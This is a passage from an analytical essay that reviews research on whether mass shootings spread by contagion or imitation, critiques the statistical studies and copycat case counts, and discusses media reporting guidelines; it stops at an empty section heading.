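The number of events limits what a null result like this can rule out. Among the 123 public shootings that Diouane and Silver count, chance would produce about 23 pairs within two weeks of each other, plus or minus about five. If each shooting triggered an average of 0.30 more at the pace in the 2015 study, there would be at least 24 extra pairs, about five times the random variation. If each triggered 0.05 more, there would be only four extra pairs, too few to distinguish from chance. Fox's study used an even smaller sample that ended earlier.

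### How definitions and seasons change the answer

The choice of baseline can make shootings look contagious when they are not. Suppose a country has 12 school shootings a year, all at random times during the nine months of term. The average is one a month over the whole year, but 12 / 9 = 1.33 a month during term. The month after a shooting will contain about 1.26 further shootings on average, slightly below the term-time rate because some shootings fall just before the summer break. An analyst who compared this with the yearly average would report 0.26 extra shootings per event, slightly more than the 0.22 in the 2015 study, although no shooting had influenced another.

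Fox raised this objection with The Trace, saying that school shootings only happen "when school is in session". It is a weaker objection to the 2015 study, which adjusted for the season. Shorter swings are harder to adjust for. If some outside cause raises the rate of killings for three weeks, a running average over a longer period will smooth out the rise, and the model will count the extra killings as contagion. Towers's team checked that their results held with different averaging periods, which makes this error less likely but can't rule it out.

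Definitions matter at least as much. The United States has no official definition of a mass shooting and no reliable official list. Towers and colleagues report that USA Today checked the FBI's records against local police documents and found them only 61% accurate. Researchers therefore use private databases with different rules. *Assessing the contagiousness of mass shootings with nonparametric Hawkes processes* (Boyd and Molyneux, 2021) applies the same method to four of these databases and compares the results.

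Their model is also self-exciting but assumes no particular shape for the decay. It first assigns each shooting a probability of being a background event and a probability of having been triggered by each earlier shooting. It uses these probabilities to estimate the background rate and how strongly shootings trigger others after various delays. It then revises the probabilities using those estimates and repeats both steps until the probabilities stop changing.

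| Database | Shootings | Further shootings triggered by each | Share of these within two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brady Campaign, 2005–2013 | 477 | 0.90 | 23% |
| Stanford, 1999–2016 | 262 | 0.72 | 60% |
| Gun Violence Archive, 2012–2020 | 2,669 | 0.66 | 90% |
| Mother Jones, 1999–2020 | 92 | 0.46 | 2% |

These figures can't all describe one phenomenon. If each shooting triggers 0.90 more on average, every independent shooting leads to a total of about ten, including itself. At 0.46, the total is less than two. Most triggered shootings occur within two weeks in the Gun Violence Archive, but almost none do in the Mother Jones data. The Brady estimate of 0.90 comes largely from the same records in which Towers's team estimated 0.28 and found no significant contagion.

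Boyd and Molyneux think their estimates are higher because contagion lasts longer than an exponential decay allows. A simpler reason may be their model's constant background rate. In the Mother Jones data, 40% of the shootings came in the last five years of a 21-year period. Because the background rate cannot rise, the model can fit such an increase only by attributing later shootings to earlier ones. Boyd and Molyneux acknowledge that a single background rate may oversimplify the trend.

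The Gun Violence Archive counts any incident with at least four people shot as a mass shooting, including gang violence. One gang shooting can lead to another within days through revenge, which would count statistically as contagion even if the second gunman never saw news coverage of the first shooting.

Boyd and Molyneux also let the strength of the effect vary with the number of people killed or injured. In all four databases, shootings in the category with the most victims triggered fewer others than those with the fewest. In the Stanford data, the multiplier was 0.13 for the largest shootings and 0.92 for the smallest. The estimates are very uncertain, but they count against the media explanation, because high casualties are one of the main things that attract coverage. *The Newsworthiness of Mass Public Shootings* (Fox, Gerdes and colleagues, 2021) found this by counting Associated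 Press stories.

### Days when disasters crowded out the news

Measuring coverage, as Fox's team did, still doesn't separate its effect from the attack's. In *The Effect of Media Coverage on Mass Shootings* (2018), the economists Michael Jetter and Jay Walker used natural disasters to find days when coverage was low for an unrelated reason. When many people die in a heatwave or a wildfire somewhere in the world, an evening bulletin has less time for shootings. If disasters don't influence American gunmen in any other way, any drop in shootings afterwards should be due to the missing coverage. Economists call a variable used this way an instrument.

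For 1,205 days between January 2013 and June 2016, they measured the share of ABC's *World News Tonight* given to items with "shooter" or "shooting" in the headline, which averaged 3.7%. They first predicted each day's coverage from disaster deaths on that day and the day before. Then they tested whether this predicted coverage could forecast the number of mass shootings (at least four people shot) over the next seven days. Both steps controlled for the month, the weekday, the long-term trend and recent shootings.

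A plain comparison of actual coverage with later shootings showed no relationship. Using the instrument, the study found that an average amount of coverage caused about three mass shootings in the following week, or 55% of all those in the sample. The effect appeared between four and ten days after the broadcast and was gone after 12 days. Two checks supported the design. Predicted coverage had no relationship with shootings in the week before it, and shootings were no rarer on days with many disaster deaths.

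Extreme weather is an imperfect instrument because a cold spell might both lead the news and keep gunmen indoors, but Jetter and Walker's estimate barely changed when they left out disasters in the United States. For the published version, *News coverage and mass shootings in the US* (2022), they used a better instrument, disasters in countries where many Americans live, and a longer period, 2006 to 2017. An economics blog post with the same title (2022) lists 132 earthquakes, 16 volcanic eruptions and ten epidemics, covering 950 of 4,383 days. A one-standard-deviation increase in shooting news raised the number of mass shootings by 0.73 standard deviations, and the effect took three to four weeks to fade.

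Their design is the only one here that can, in principle, isolate the effect of the news, but the size of the result is the best reason to doubt it. In the 2022 data, a standard deviation of news was roughly 0.4 of an item on one programme. Mass shootings, now defined as those with four or more deaths, occurred on about 6% of days, so their standard deviation was about 0.25 a day. The estimated effect is 73% of that, or 0.18 shootings a day. Less than half a news item would therefore add about three times the average daily number of shootings. If the count covers a week instead of a day, the same amount of news would roughly double the number of shootings. In the 2018 version, one of the checks implied that average coverage explained 96% of all deaths in mass shootings. It is hard to believe that ending one evening bulletin's coverage would prevent almost all of these deaths.

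ABC's bulletin stands in for the rest of the media, and a disaster that displaces a story there will displace it elsewhere. That makes the numbers less absurd, but a large earthquake also displaces stories about political rows, other crimes and arguments over gun laws, and the method attributes any effect of their absence to the missing shooting stories. The displaced stories are also mostly minor. No editor would drop the El Paso attack for an earthquake overseas, so the estimate mainly reflects stories of marginal interest, where a powerful effect would be surprising.

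The 2018 instrument also depended on very few days. When Jetter and Walker dropped the four observations with the most extreme death tolls, the measured strength of the link between disasters and coverage fell from 14.0 to 8.2, below the minimum of ten that researchers usually want. The effect remained, but the evidence for it was weaker. Jetter and Walker also need to explain why the plain comparison shows no relationship. They suggest that hidden factors mask the effect. Social unrest, for example, could take time away from shooting stories while making shootings more likely. But these factors would have to almost exactly cancel out an effect that supposedly accounts for half of all shootings.

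Jetter and Walker also looked for the reason behind the effect. Murders overall did not rise after news of shootings, which suggests that the news doesn't make people more violent in general. Mass shootings were no rarer on days when other events, such as the Super Bowl, were sure to dominate the news, and they took this as evidence against fame-seeking. But an attacker who wants to be remembered for decades may not care what else is in the news that day. They also found that mass shootings were more common after the anniversaries of the deadliest earlier ones, and read this as a sign of copying.

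Walker told The Trace it was "not totally surprising" that his results differed from Fox's, given the different samples and methods. That is true, but it doesn't help much in deciding whose results to trust.

### Where the evidence stands in 2026

Two recent analyses either suggest a weak effect or leave the question open. In *Temporal analysis of the clustering and hypothesized social contagion of mass killing*, Hornberger, King and Jacobson (2025) compared the timing of public mass killings with what a constant underlying rate would produce. Diouane and Silver report that the study detected no prominent contagion but found some evidence of a subtle effect.

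Diouane and Silver studied 200 public mass shootings from 1966 to 2024 to see whether one attacker's fate influences the next attacker's. The attacker died at the scene in 128 of the shootings and survived in 72. Their model resembles the 2015 one, but it estimates the average number of attacks that each attack triggers separately for each of the four combinations of earlier and later outcome. In the combination with by far the largest estimate, each attack that the attacker survived triggered an average of 0.34 attacks in which the attacker died (interval 0.09 to 0.81), with a typical delay of 20 days. That would account for about 25 of the 128.

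This could be an effect of media coverage. Fox and colleagues found that shootings that end in an arrest receive more coverage than those that end in the attacker's death, and Diouane and Silver suggest that arrested attackers inspire others by staying in public view through the investigation and trial. However, Diouane and Silver's model assumes a constant baseline, while attacks in which the perpetrator died rose from 41 in the 33 years before 2000 to 87 in the 25 years after. The model for the whole period fitted these attacks poorly. When they analysed the years from 2000 separately, the estimate dropped to 0.25 and the delay to four days, which is a short time for a trial to have any influence. Their method also allowed only values between zero and one, so every estimate had to be positive.

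Diouane and Silver say they are not assessing whether one shooting makes another more likely, but their numbers are difficult to read any other way because their model estimates additional attacks. To test the influence of an attacker's fate alone, they would have to take the attacks as given and compare how likely an attacker is to die after each outcome of an earlier attack.

The evidence is against a strong short-term contagion effect for public mass shootings, the attacks people usually have in mind when they worry about copycats. If each attack led to 0.30 further attacks, the effect should be visible in the American record, but studies of public shootings have mostly not found one. The best evidence of contagion comes from wider collections of killings that the national news largely ignored, and the one study that tried to isolate the effect of news coverage found an effect too large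 to accept at face value. A weak effect may well exist. At about five public mass shootings a year, even 0.05 further attacks each would mean one more every four years, which no current data set could detect. These models would also miss imitation that comes years later, like the office fire on the anniversary of the mill fire.

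## Attackers who modelled themselves on earlier attackers

The statistics on clustering cover days and weeks, but people who copy a particular attacker usually act much later. Diouane and Silver use the term "specific contagion" for cases in which someone takes an earlier attacker as a role model and attempts a similar attack. The criminologists Adam Lankford and Jason Silva assembled 205 such cases, and PsyPost's *New research reveals an alarming fact about copycat mass shooters* summarises the results. On average, the copycats attacked nearly eight years after their role models, and almost 80% attacked more than a year later.

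The evidence for this slower imitation comes from what attackers wrote, said and searched for. It therefore depends heavily on how researchers chose their cases and what they counted as a link between attackers.

### Role models

Langman (2017), in *Different Types of Role Model Influence and Fame Seeking Among Mass Killers*, counted a case of role model influence only if the attackers had acknowledged it themselves, in speech or writing, or if investigators had found evidence of it on their computers or among their belongings. He searched two of his own lists, one of 48 school shooters and one of 55 mass killers influenced by historical figures or earlier attackers, and found 32 cases. These cases show what the influence looks like, but they can't show how common it is because everyone on the second list had been influenced by someone.

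In June 1988, a magazine ran a story about a woman who had attacked an elementary school in Illinois. A young man in South Carolina read it every day until September, when he attacked an elementary school himself. After his capture, he said he might have copied her. Others travelled to the scene of an earlier attack, borrowed phrases from an attacker's writings or dressed like him. The man who attacked a school in Emsdetten, Germany, in 2006 wrote that he seemed to be reliving the life of one of the Columbine attackers. Most of the 32 attackers did not take their tactics from their role models.

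Five of these attackers struck within two months of a shooting they had talked about. All five were 14 or 15, and they seem to have done little research or planning. School shooters in their thirties and older typically did not model themselves on an earlier attacker.

Langman also traces sequences of attacks, including one that runs from Columbine to Virginia Tech, Northern Illinois University, Sandy Hook, and then both Arapahoe High School and Umpqua Community College. At each step, the later attacker admired an earlier one or took inspiration from him, though Langman says that no attack was the sole cause of the next. The sequences also look simpler than the evidence behind them. The Umpqua attacker was interested in several predecessors, so Umpqua also appears in a second sequence, which runs through a 2015 shooting in Roanoke.

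Langman's longer case list, *Role Models, Contagions, and Copycats* (2016), uses a looser rule. It includes both documented and speculative influences and, for simplicity, calls them all "role models". For example, it lists the Columbine attackers as role models for a 2005 school shooter in Minnesota who had mentioned Columbine in a short story, although Langman notes in the entry that nothing directly indicates they influenced him. Counting the entries would therefore overstate the number of copycats.

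Lankford and Silva accepted references in manifestos and social media posts, as well as investigators' findings, as evidence that an attacker had copied an earlier one. They compared the pairs of copycats and role models with 2,000 simulated pairs, which matched copycats with attackers drawn at random from a worldwide set of 857. Copycats resembled their role models in age, sex and race more than chance would predict, and were nearly three times as likely as chance would predict to choose the same type of place.

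The copycat and role model were of the same sex in 98% of cases, but if 95% of attackers are male, random pairs would match about 90% of the time (0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905). The resemblance may also come from how people choose their role models. A 17-year-old who already wants to attack his school will probably find another teenager more appealing than a middle-aged man who shot his colleagues.

Copycats killed ten fewer people on average than their role models. PsyPost suggests that an act may lose intensity as people copy it, but a simpler explanation is enough. Attackers become famous enough to copy by killing unusually many people, so almost any other attacker would kill fewer.

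A narrower definition gives far fewer cases. *Mass shootings and the copycat effect*, a 2025 study of countries other than the United States, counted attackers who had copied an earlier attacker's methods and found 21 in nine countries between 1999 and 2022.

### Plots that cite Columbine

Journalists have counted plots as well as completed attacks. *Columbine Shootings' Grim Legacy* (Thomas, Levine and colleagues, 2014) describes an ABC News investigation that tied at least 17 attacks and 36 alleged plots or serious threats to Columbine. A year later, Mother Jones counted 74 plots and attacks, in 30 states, whose suspects said Columbine had inspired them. Hot Air's *How the media inspires mass shooters* (2015) reprints the main figures. Police stopped 53 of the plots before anyone was hurt, and the other 21 became attacks that killed 89 victims.

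*The Columbine Effect* (Beyond Labels, 2015) quotes Mother Jones's breakdown of the 74 cases. In at least 14, suspects planned to attack on the anniversary of Columbine, and in 13 they wanted to kill more people than the Columbine attackers had. In at least ten, suspects called the pair heroes, idols, martyrs or God. By 2019 the total had passed 100, according to The Hill's *Investigation shows more than 100 copycat shooters inspired by Columbine since 1999*. But Mother Jones, citing an FBI study, named grievances and behavioural problems as the main reasons for such plots.

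The US Secret Service has studied plots to attack schools that somebody reported in time. According to *Disrupting school violence*, a summary by the school safety company Gaggle, in 43% of the plots at least one student was interested in Columbine. Mid-Utah Radio's *‘Targeted violence’ against schools preventable* reports that 15 of the plots were planned for April, probably because of the Columbine anniversary.

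Looking only at foiled plots probably exaggerates the role of Columbine, because mentioning it is one of the things that gets a student reported. A boy who is planning an attack and tells a classmate that he admires the Columbine attackers is more likely to be reported than one who talks only about his hatred of a teacher.

In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Columbine became a blueprint for school shooters* (2019), the criminologists Jillian Peterson and James Densley counted 46 mass shootings and active-shooter incidents at American schools since Columbine. They included only incidents in which someone fired a gun on campus. They write that in 20 of the 46, the attacker deliberately used Columbine as a model. They think it gave later attackers a "script" for how to behave, dress and speak.

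Their examples vary widely in strength. One attacker had run an online account in tribute to the Columbine attackers. Another shot at a teacher who wouldn't praise a singer wrongly blamed for Columbine. Others had discussed the massacre with classmates or joked about it. "Columbine" also soon became a name for school shootings in general, so a student who told up to a dozen people in 2001 that he would "pull a Columbine" may have meant only that he was going to shoot people at school.

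### Fame

The desire for fame is the motive that most directly connects role models with publicity. Lankford (2016), in *Fame-Seeking Rampage Shooters*, looked for explicit statements of this desire in every suicide note, manifesto and video he could find, and in earlier research and press reports. He did not count attackers merely because they had left a manifesto or staged the attack theatrically. He found 24 fame-seekers between 1966 and 2015, and compared the 18 from the United States with 201 other American attackers from a New York police list.

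The fame-seekers were younger than the comparison group, with an average age of 20 versus 35, and killed more people, 7.2 on average versus 3.0. Both differences are statistically significant, but the way Lankford gathered his cases could explain much of each. Four of the five academic studies he started from dealt only with school shooters, who are mostly young, while the comparison group included attackers of every kind. And when an attack kills many people, police and reporters search harder for the attacker's writings and are more likely to publish what they find.

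The average number of deaths also depends heavily on three attacks. A mean of 7.2 for 18 attackers is about 130 deaths. Virginia Tech accounts for 32 of these and the killings at the school in Sandy Hook for 26. Columbine's 13 seem to count twice, once for each attacker. That leaves 46 deaths among the other 14 fame-seekers, or 3.3 each, though a fair comparison would drop the deadliest attacks from the other group too. The three attacks may have been so deadly because the attackers wanted fame, but three attacks are too few to establish a general pattern.

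Even explicit statements need interpretation. Lankford's list includes a 1997 school shooter who wrote that his attack "was not a cry for attention" but also that the day would go down in history. It excludes the man who attacked the University of Texas in 1966, because Lankford could find no explicit statement from him that he wanted headlines, although his biographer had claimed he did. Langman includes him, relying on the same biographer, despite the rule about attackers' own words.

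### What a reference to an earlier attacker can mean

An attacker who refers to a predecessor may have got the idea of killing from him. But he may also have taken only a date or a method, or wanted people to remember the two of them together. Or he may have become interested in the earlier attack after deciding on his own to kill.

The best evidence that someone got the idea from an earlier attack is a change in them soon after they learned about it. Langman cites a school shooter who told investigators in 2007 that he had watched a documentary about Columbine and thought of attacking shortly afterwards. Another, who attacked a middle school in Reno in 2006, said he thought that if the Columbine attackers could do it, so could he. That sounds like the loss of restraint in Wheeler's theory. But both gave these explanations after arrest, when a teenager has good reason to shift some of the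 blame to a film or another person.

The significance of an attack's date is easier to establish than other links to an earlier attack, but it is weaker evidence of imitation. The man who killed nine people in Munich in 2016 chose the fifth anniversary of the 2011 attacks in Norway. A student who stabbed classmates in Murrysville, Pennsylvania, in 2014 had wanted to attack on the Columbine anniversary, but he found that his school would be closed that day, so he chose the birthday of one of the Columbine attackers. By then he had presumably already decided to attack and was choosing a day.

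The Murrysville attacker also wrote that the attack would never have happened without the Columbine pair. But he regarded one of the pair as a god and himself as a prophet, so he had reason to credit them whether or not they inspired the attack. His statement is at least as good evidence that he wanted to be seen as their successor as it is that they inspired him. The Emsdetten attacker wanted this too, and hoped that others would follow him in turn.

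The hardest possibility to rule out is that an attacker became interested in earlier attacks only after deciding to carry out his own. A month after Columbine, a student shot several others at Heritage High School in Georgia. In a statement written beforehand, he said he had been planning the attack for years. Afterwards he said that he had just got the idea from Columbine and had timed the attack to fall exactly a month later. If the earlier statement is true, he took only the date from Columbine, and perhaps the nerve to act. He may have exaggerated in either account, boasting of long planning before the attack or trying to seem impressionable once he was a defendant.

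Dated records from before an attack are more reliable. The official report on the 2007 Virginia Tech shooting describes a paper that the attacker wrote in eighth grade, soon after Columbine, which expressed thoughts of suicide and homicide. According to someone familiar with the paper, he wanted to repeat Columbine. His interest in Columbine came long before any known plan, so he did not pick it up while preparing. But he attacked eight years later, and much else happened to him in between.

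### The True Crime Community

Some attackers shared their interest in earlier killers with other people. The Sandy Hook attacker, who had no group of friends, spent time on an online forum about mass murderers, where nobody objected when he praised the murderers. Langman thinks such a forum can act as a "virtual peer group" that makes an interest in killing seem normal.

The True Crime Community is a much larger and looser fandom, spread across TikTok, X, Tumblr and Discord. Its members share edited videos, memes and biographical details of attackers. Early researchers tended to assume that its Columbine fans approved of the massacre. More recent work, as CREST's *How not to make a violent copycat* describes it, found that many sympathised with the bullying the attackers were supposed to have suffered but did not condone what they did. (CREST is a British centre for research on security threats.)

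Drawing on more than three years of undercover research, Herberhold (2026) divides members of the true crime community into three types in *The ‘True Crime Community Stoplight Model’*. "Romanticizers" have a parasocial relationship with a favourite attacker, a bond they feel with someone who does not know them. They project romantic or sexual feelings onto the attacker and often state in their profiles that they don't condone violence. "Idolizers" condone violence and copy an attacker's appearance and writing style, but lack the capability to attack. "Identifiers" feel inspired and able to carry out their own attack. Many members have a history of self-harm, suicide attempts or eating disorders, and Herberhold considers them more of a danger to themselves than to others.

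Herberhold connects the fandom with four recent attacks. Three were at schools in Madison, Wisconsin (December 2024), Nashville, Tennessee (January 2025), and Evergreen, Colorado (September 2025). The fourth was in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where eight people died in February 2026. The Madison attacker was a girl who appears to have drawn inspiration from male attackers. This surprised Lankford, who told PsyPost that copycats and their role models are usually the same sex.

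A connection with the fandom does not show that the fandom caused an attack. Herberhold infers from the Tumbler Ridge attacker's online activity that she was "likely" a member, and her motive remains unclear. The attacker also had access to firearms, had been in a psychiatric hospital more than two years earlier, and led an unstable and isolated life. Any of these could have mattered more than the fandom or led her to it.

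The classification also doesn't show that anyone could have picked her out in advance. Herberhold places her among the Identifiers, but that category consists of people moving towards an attack, so nearly every attacker from the fandom would be classified that way afterwards. To test the model, someone would have to classify members first and then see which ones became violent. Herberhold doesn't give the size of each group.

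The fandom's response to Tumbler Ridge is better documented. Members quickly circulated the attacker's photographs and made admiring videos, some with AI animation tools. Some commented on her looks, and others approved of the number of victims. A potential attacker who hoped for fans could see from this response that an attack could attract them.

### Attackers who studied Columbine and people who study Columbine

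Almost all of this evidence comes from studying people who had already attacked. It can show what share of attackers had studied Columbine, but not what share of the people who study Columbine go on to attack. For example, at least two attackers, including the one in Munich, owned a book by Langman on the psychology of school shooters, but most of its buyers were presumably teachers, parents and psychologists.

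Let A stand for carrying out a school shooting and C for having an interest in Columbine. Bayes' theorem relates the two shares:

P(A | C) = P(C | A) × P(A) / P(C)

In Peterson and Densley's count, P(C | A), the share of attackers who had an interest in Columbine, is 20/46, or 43%. Suppose that 100 million students passed through American schools in the 20 years they covered, and that each of the 46 shootings had one attacker. The risk that a student with an interest in Columbine became an attacker then depends on how many students had that interest, which nobody has measured.

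| Students with an interest in Columbine | Attackers among them | Attackers among other students | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 3.8 million | 76 |
| 20% | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 3.1 million | 3 |
| 43% | 1 in 2.2 million | 1 in 2.2 million | 1 |

If only 1% of students had an interest in Columbine, that interest would be a strong warning sign, although 49,999 out of every 50,000 interested students would never attack anyone. It would be useless as a warning sign if 43% had one. The definition of interest therefore matters a great deal. Peterson and Densley list both running a tribute account and discussing Columbine with classmates as ties to the massacre, but few teenagers run such accounts, while a great many must have discussed it with classmates.

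*How Columbine Shaped 25 Years of School Safety* (Blad, 2024) describes the same difficulty with other traits. The Secret Service concluded in 2001 that grievance, suicidal thoughts and a sense of being bullied were common among school attackers, but too common among other students to serve as a checklist. After the Munich attack, Langman said much the same about research into earlier killers, calling it one possible warning sign among many (Claims Journal, 2016).

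People who already want to kill are more likely to read about killers, so even a ratio of 76 would not show that this interest had made anyone more dangerous.

### Imitation without more attacks

Imitation could still do harm without increasing the number of attacks. For example, an attacker who wants to outdo a famous predecessor might kill ten people instead of five. A role model might also lead someone to attack a school instead of a workplace, so that the victims are children. Lankford makes the related point that the number of fame-seekers could grow while the total number of attackers stayed the same.

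Imitation may also change who attacks. According to the "thresholds of violence" theory, the first person in a sequence needs to be very disturbed to act, but later ones need less of a push because others have already acted. In a study summarised by the University of Alabama, Lankford examined this idea by comparing two attackers who struck within days of each other. The first had more psychological problems and a more violent past, and the second seemed more influenced by violent role models. However, the two had a lot in common, and a single pair is weak evidence about attackers in general.

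In two of Langman's cases, publicity or a role model may have led someone who was suicidal to attack others. A teenager who attacked a school in Bethel, Alaska, in 1997 had planned only to kill himself until a friend told him that shooting other people would make him famous. Before the 2006 attack at Orange High School in North Carolina, the attacker tried to kill himself on the anniversary of Columbine. His father stopped him, which he took as a sign that God wanted him to carry out a massacre like Columbine. If so, these influences added to the total number of attacks, but a few such cases over several decades would be too few to show up in national counts.

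This makes imitation a reasonable concern even for someone who doubts that coverage raises the number of attacks. Imitation is also hard to test for, because followers often resemble their models before they begin copying them. Lankford (2024) compared the man who attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 with seven copycats and found them alike in ideology and social isolation as well as in how they attacked. Some of the copycats might have chosen similar victims without his example. To find out, researchers would have to compare copycats with attackers of the same age and beliefs who had no role model, and see whether the copycats chose different targets or killed more people.

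## Reporting guidelines and whether they work

If news coverage contributes to even a few deaths, journalists could prevent some of them by reporting differently. Suicide specialists have worked on that assumption since the 1980s. Since 2012, campaigners have pressed for similar restraint in coverage of mass shootings, with much less evidence.

### What the suicide guidelines ask for

The World Health Organization (WHO) first issued advice to journalists on suicide in 2000. In the fourth and current edition, *Preventing suicide* (2023), WHO accepts that some suicides are newsworthy and lists what coverage should include and leave out. Most of the main rules fit a mechanism researchers have proposed for imitation.

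| Subject of the rule | What WHO asks for | Mechanism it is meant to interrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Prominence | Keep the story off the front page and out of the lead slot | Mass exposure, and the impression that society honours the death |
| Repetition | Don't rerun the story for each small update | Repeated exposure of the same vulnerable people |
| Method | Leave it out, or mention it once in general terms | Learning how to do it |
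| Location | Don't name or picture the place | A site gaining a reputation that draws others |
| Simple explanations | Don't attribute the death to one cause, such as a break-up | Identification by people with the same trouble |
| Help information | List a few crisis services, ideally at the start | Distress with no alternative in view |
| Stories of recovery | Describe how people came through a crisis | Having only a death to imitate |

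The rule on methods has the best support, because deaths by the same method rise most steeply after a celebrity's suicide. The evidence on prominence is more limited. WHO cites a study by Madelyn Gould and colleagues, which found that teenage suicide clusters in the United States often began after newspaper stories that were more prominent and detailed than others.

Some of WHO's smaller rules have less obvious reasons. WHO advises against printing lists of myths about suicide because readers tend to remember the myth and forget the correction. It discourages pictures of the scene because a vulnerable reader may recall one much later, during a crisis. It also warns that too many stories can harm a community, even if they are all about prevention.

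WHO cites eight randomised trials for the two rules about help and recovery, along with a hip-hop song named after the number of an American suicide helpline. In the 34 days when the song attracted most attention, the helpline took over 9,000 more calls than expected, and the United States recorded 245 fewer suicides, a fall of 5.5%. If the extra calls explained the whole fall, about one in 37 would have prevented a death. That seems too many, so either the song also helped people who never called or part of the fall had another cause.

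### Vienna and after

The best-known evidence that guidelines save lives comes from Vienna's underground railway. In mid-1987 the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention issued guidelines and campaigned for newspapers to follow them. *Preventing Suicide by Influencing Mass-Media Reporting*, by Etzersdorfer and Sonneck, reports that coverage changed markedly and that suicides and attempts on the underground fell by more than 80% between the first and second halves of the year and were still low in 1996. WHO, citing the same research group, gives a 75% fall in underground suicides and a 20% fall in the city's overall suicide rate.

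The study had no control group, such as a similar city whose newspapers did not change their reporting, so anything else that changed in Vienna in 1987 could have contributed to the fall. If the association acted because the numbers had become alarming, some of the fall may also have been a return to normal, since better periods tend to follow unusually bad ones. A return to normal would not easily explain a drop this large that lasted nine years.

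The 20% fall in suicides overall is harder to interpret. Most of it must have come from methods other than the underground. If all of it had come from the underground, where suicides fell by 75%, underground deaths would have made up 0.20 / 0.75 = 27% of all suicides in Vienna, an implausible share for one method. People evidently did not just switch from one method to another, which is encouraging. But either stories about the underground had been prompting suicides by other methods too, or something besides the guidelines was bringing the city's rate down.

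The cooperating newspapers reached more people in some Austrian regions than in others, so comparing regions is a rough substitute for having a control group. WHO reports that the national suicide rate fell after the association distributed the guidelines repeatedly, and fell most where cooperation was strongest. The estimated reduction was 81 suicides a year, with an interval from 13 to 149. A nationwide change, such as better treatment for depression, would not obviously lower the rate more in the regions where those newspapers sold best, although the regions may have differed in other ways.

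Few researchers have followed this up. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides*, a meta-analysis that covers work up to November 2025, found 15 studies from 11 countries, only three of which measured suicides. The other results concern what journalists wrote. After new guidelines appeared, stories were 33% more likely to follow the rule against describing the method (interval 15% to 53%) and 16% more likely to avoid giving a single explanation (2% to 33%). These are relative increases, so if 45% of stories left out the method beforehand, about 60% would do so afterwards.

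Compliance with guidelines can be poor even when the death is very famous. *Media coverage of Robin Williams' suicide in the United States* examined 63 articles about the actor. None called the suicide "successful", but 46% described the method and only 11% told readers where to find help. Journalists seem more willing to change their wording than to leave out a fact. *Online media reporting of suicidal behaviour in Ghana* found that 92.7% of 288 online reports named the method and two-thirds described it in detail.

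South Korea provides weak evidence that partial compliance helps. Suicides rose there after three celebrities died by suicide in 2017 and 2018, but *The Werther effect following the suicides of three korean celebrities (2017–2018)* found a smaller rise than studies from before the country adopted version 3.0 of its reporting guidelines. Those studies concerned different celebrities, and the effect varies greatly between celebrities. Much of the material on video sites and social networks did not follow the guidelines.

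### Withholding the attacker's name

The WHO covers mass killings in a two-page annex and acknowledges that the research on imitation is less extensive. It refers journalists to SAVE, an American suicide prevention charity, which recommends minimal reporting on attackers because others might identify with them or be inspired by them.

Two American campaigns try to limit the fame that attackers gain from coverage. Tom and Caren Teves founded No Notoriety after their son died in the 2012 attack on a cinema in Aurora, Colorado. A police training centre at Texas State University coordinates the other, Don't Name Them. Nieman Reports' *When you see me on the news, you'll know who I am* explains that, despite the slogans, neither campaign wants a complete ban on names. No Notoriety accepts reporting on an attacker's background and motives, but asks journalists to play down the name and face unless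 the attacker is at large, never share a manifesto, and give the victims more prominence. Don't Name Them also advises police on what to say at briefings, and holds that the name is no longer part of the story once the attacker is in custody.

Lankford and Madfis (2018), in *Don't Name Them, Don't Show Them, but Report Everything Else*, propose that news organisations stop publishing the names and faces of mass killers, including those from the past, but report everything else in as much detail as they like. They make exceptions for suspects on the run and for footage that matters for other reasons, in which editors should blur the face. They argue that the public loses little without the name because it learns nothing from it about why someone attacked, while would-be attackers lose the prospect of becoming famous and of gaining more personal fame by killing more people.

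They cite several precedents for withholding names or images. Sports broadcasters cut away from fans who run onto the field, because the attention would reward them and encourage others. American newspapers generally don't name people who report a sexual assault, even in cases that attract enormous interest. And in 2016 the Canadian press covered a school shooting in La Loche, Saskatchewan, in detail without naming the 17-year-old suspect, whose identity the law protected.

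The La Loche coverage also shows a gap in the proposal. One newspaper reported that other students had bullied the suspect relentlessly and mocked his ears. Lankford and Madfis treat this coverage as a model, but it is close to the kind of simple explanation that WHO advises against in reporting suicide, and a reader with the same grievance might recognise himself in it. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Should mass shooters remain nameless?*, the criminologist James Alan Fox makes a similar objection, arguing that the problem is irrelevant detail about attackers' writings and backgrounds, which "unnecessarily humanizes them", rather than their names.

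Lankford and Madfis have a good reason to keep attackers' backgrounds in news coverage. Families and friends have stopped many attacks by reporting what they noticed, and stories about earlier attackers may teach people what to notice. These stories also supply much of the data researchers use. If coverage spreads imitation mainly by offering fame, omitting the name should achieve most of the benefit. If it matters more that readers identify with the attacker, an anonymous but sympathetic life story might do nearly as much harm as one with a name. Nobody appears to have compared the effects of the two kinds of story.

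### How far newsrooms comply

American journalists name attackers less than they used to. In *News media heeding call to limit naming perpetrators in mass shootings*, Hrach analysed articles from the week after each attack between 1999 and 2021. Deadlier attacks led to more naming throughout the period, but after allowing for the number of deaths, naming began to decline in 2012. The police have encouraged this. After a 2021 shooting in Collierville, Tennessee, an officer held up a sheet of paper with the attacker's name on it to avoid saying it aloud. After an attack killed 12 people in Virginia Beach in 2019, the vast majority of newspapers and television stations avoided the attacker's name unless they thought it absolutely necessary, according to Poynter, a journalism training institute.

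Comparisons of particular attacks are less encouraging. Durosky, Newman and Holton (2023) studied 641 newspaper articles about Columbine and the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, and found that a larger share of local articles named the attacker after Parkland. This may be partly because the Parkland attacker survived to face trial, and arrests prolong coverage. Hume and Perreault (2022), in *Media and Mass Shootings*, found that the attackers dominated CNN's first two days of coverage of both shootings. Newspapers also name past attackers when they don't need to. More than a quarter of the articles studied in *A comparative content analysis of newspaper coverage* named people who had committed gun violence, although the articles were about laws that let courts remove guns from dangerous people.

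Counting articles can also overstate how well the policy works, because some articles reach far more people than others. CJR's *What we learned from analyzing thousands of stories on the Christchurch shooting* examined 6,337 stories from five English-speaking countries about the 2019 attacks on two mosques in New Zealand. Fewer than a fifth of the stories named the attacker. Only 14% of American publications named him, against 30% of British ones. But of the 98 stories that drew at least 50,000 Facebook shares each, 47% named him. The name may not be why people shared them, since outlets with huge followings, such as the BBC, were among those that used it. The most popular story of the week was a set of biographies of the victims, with almost 1.4 million shares.

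### Whether it has prevented attacks

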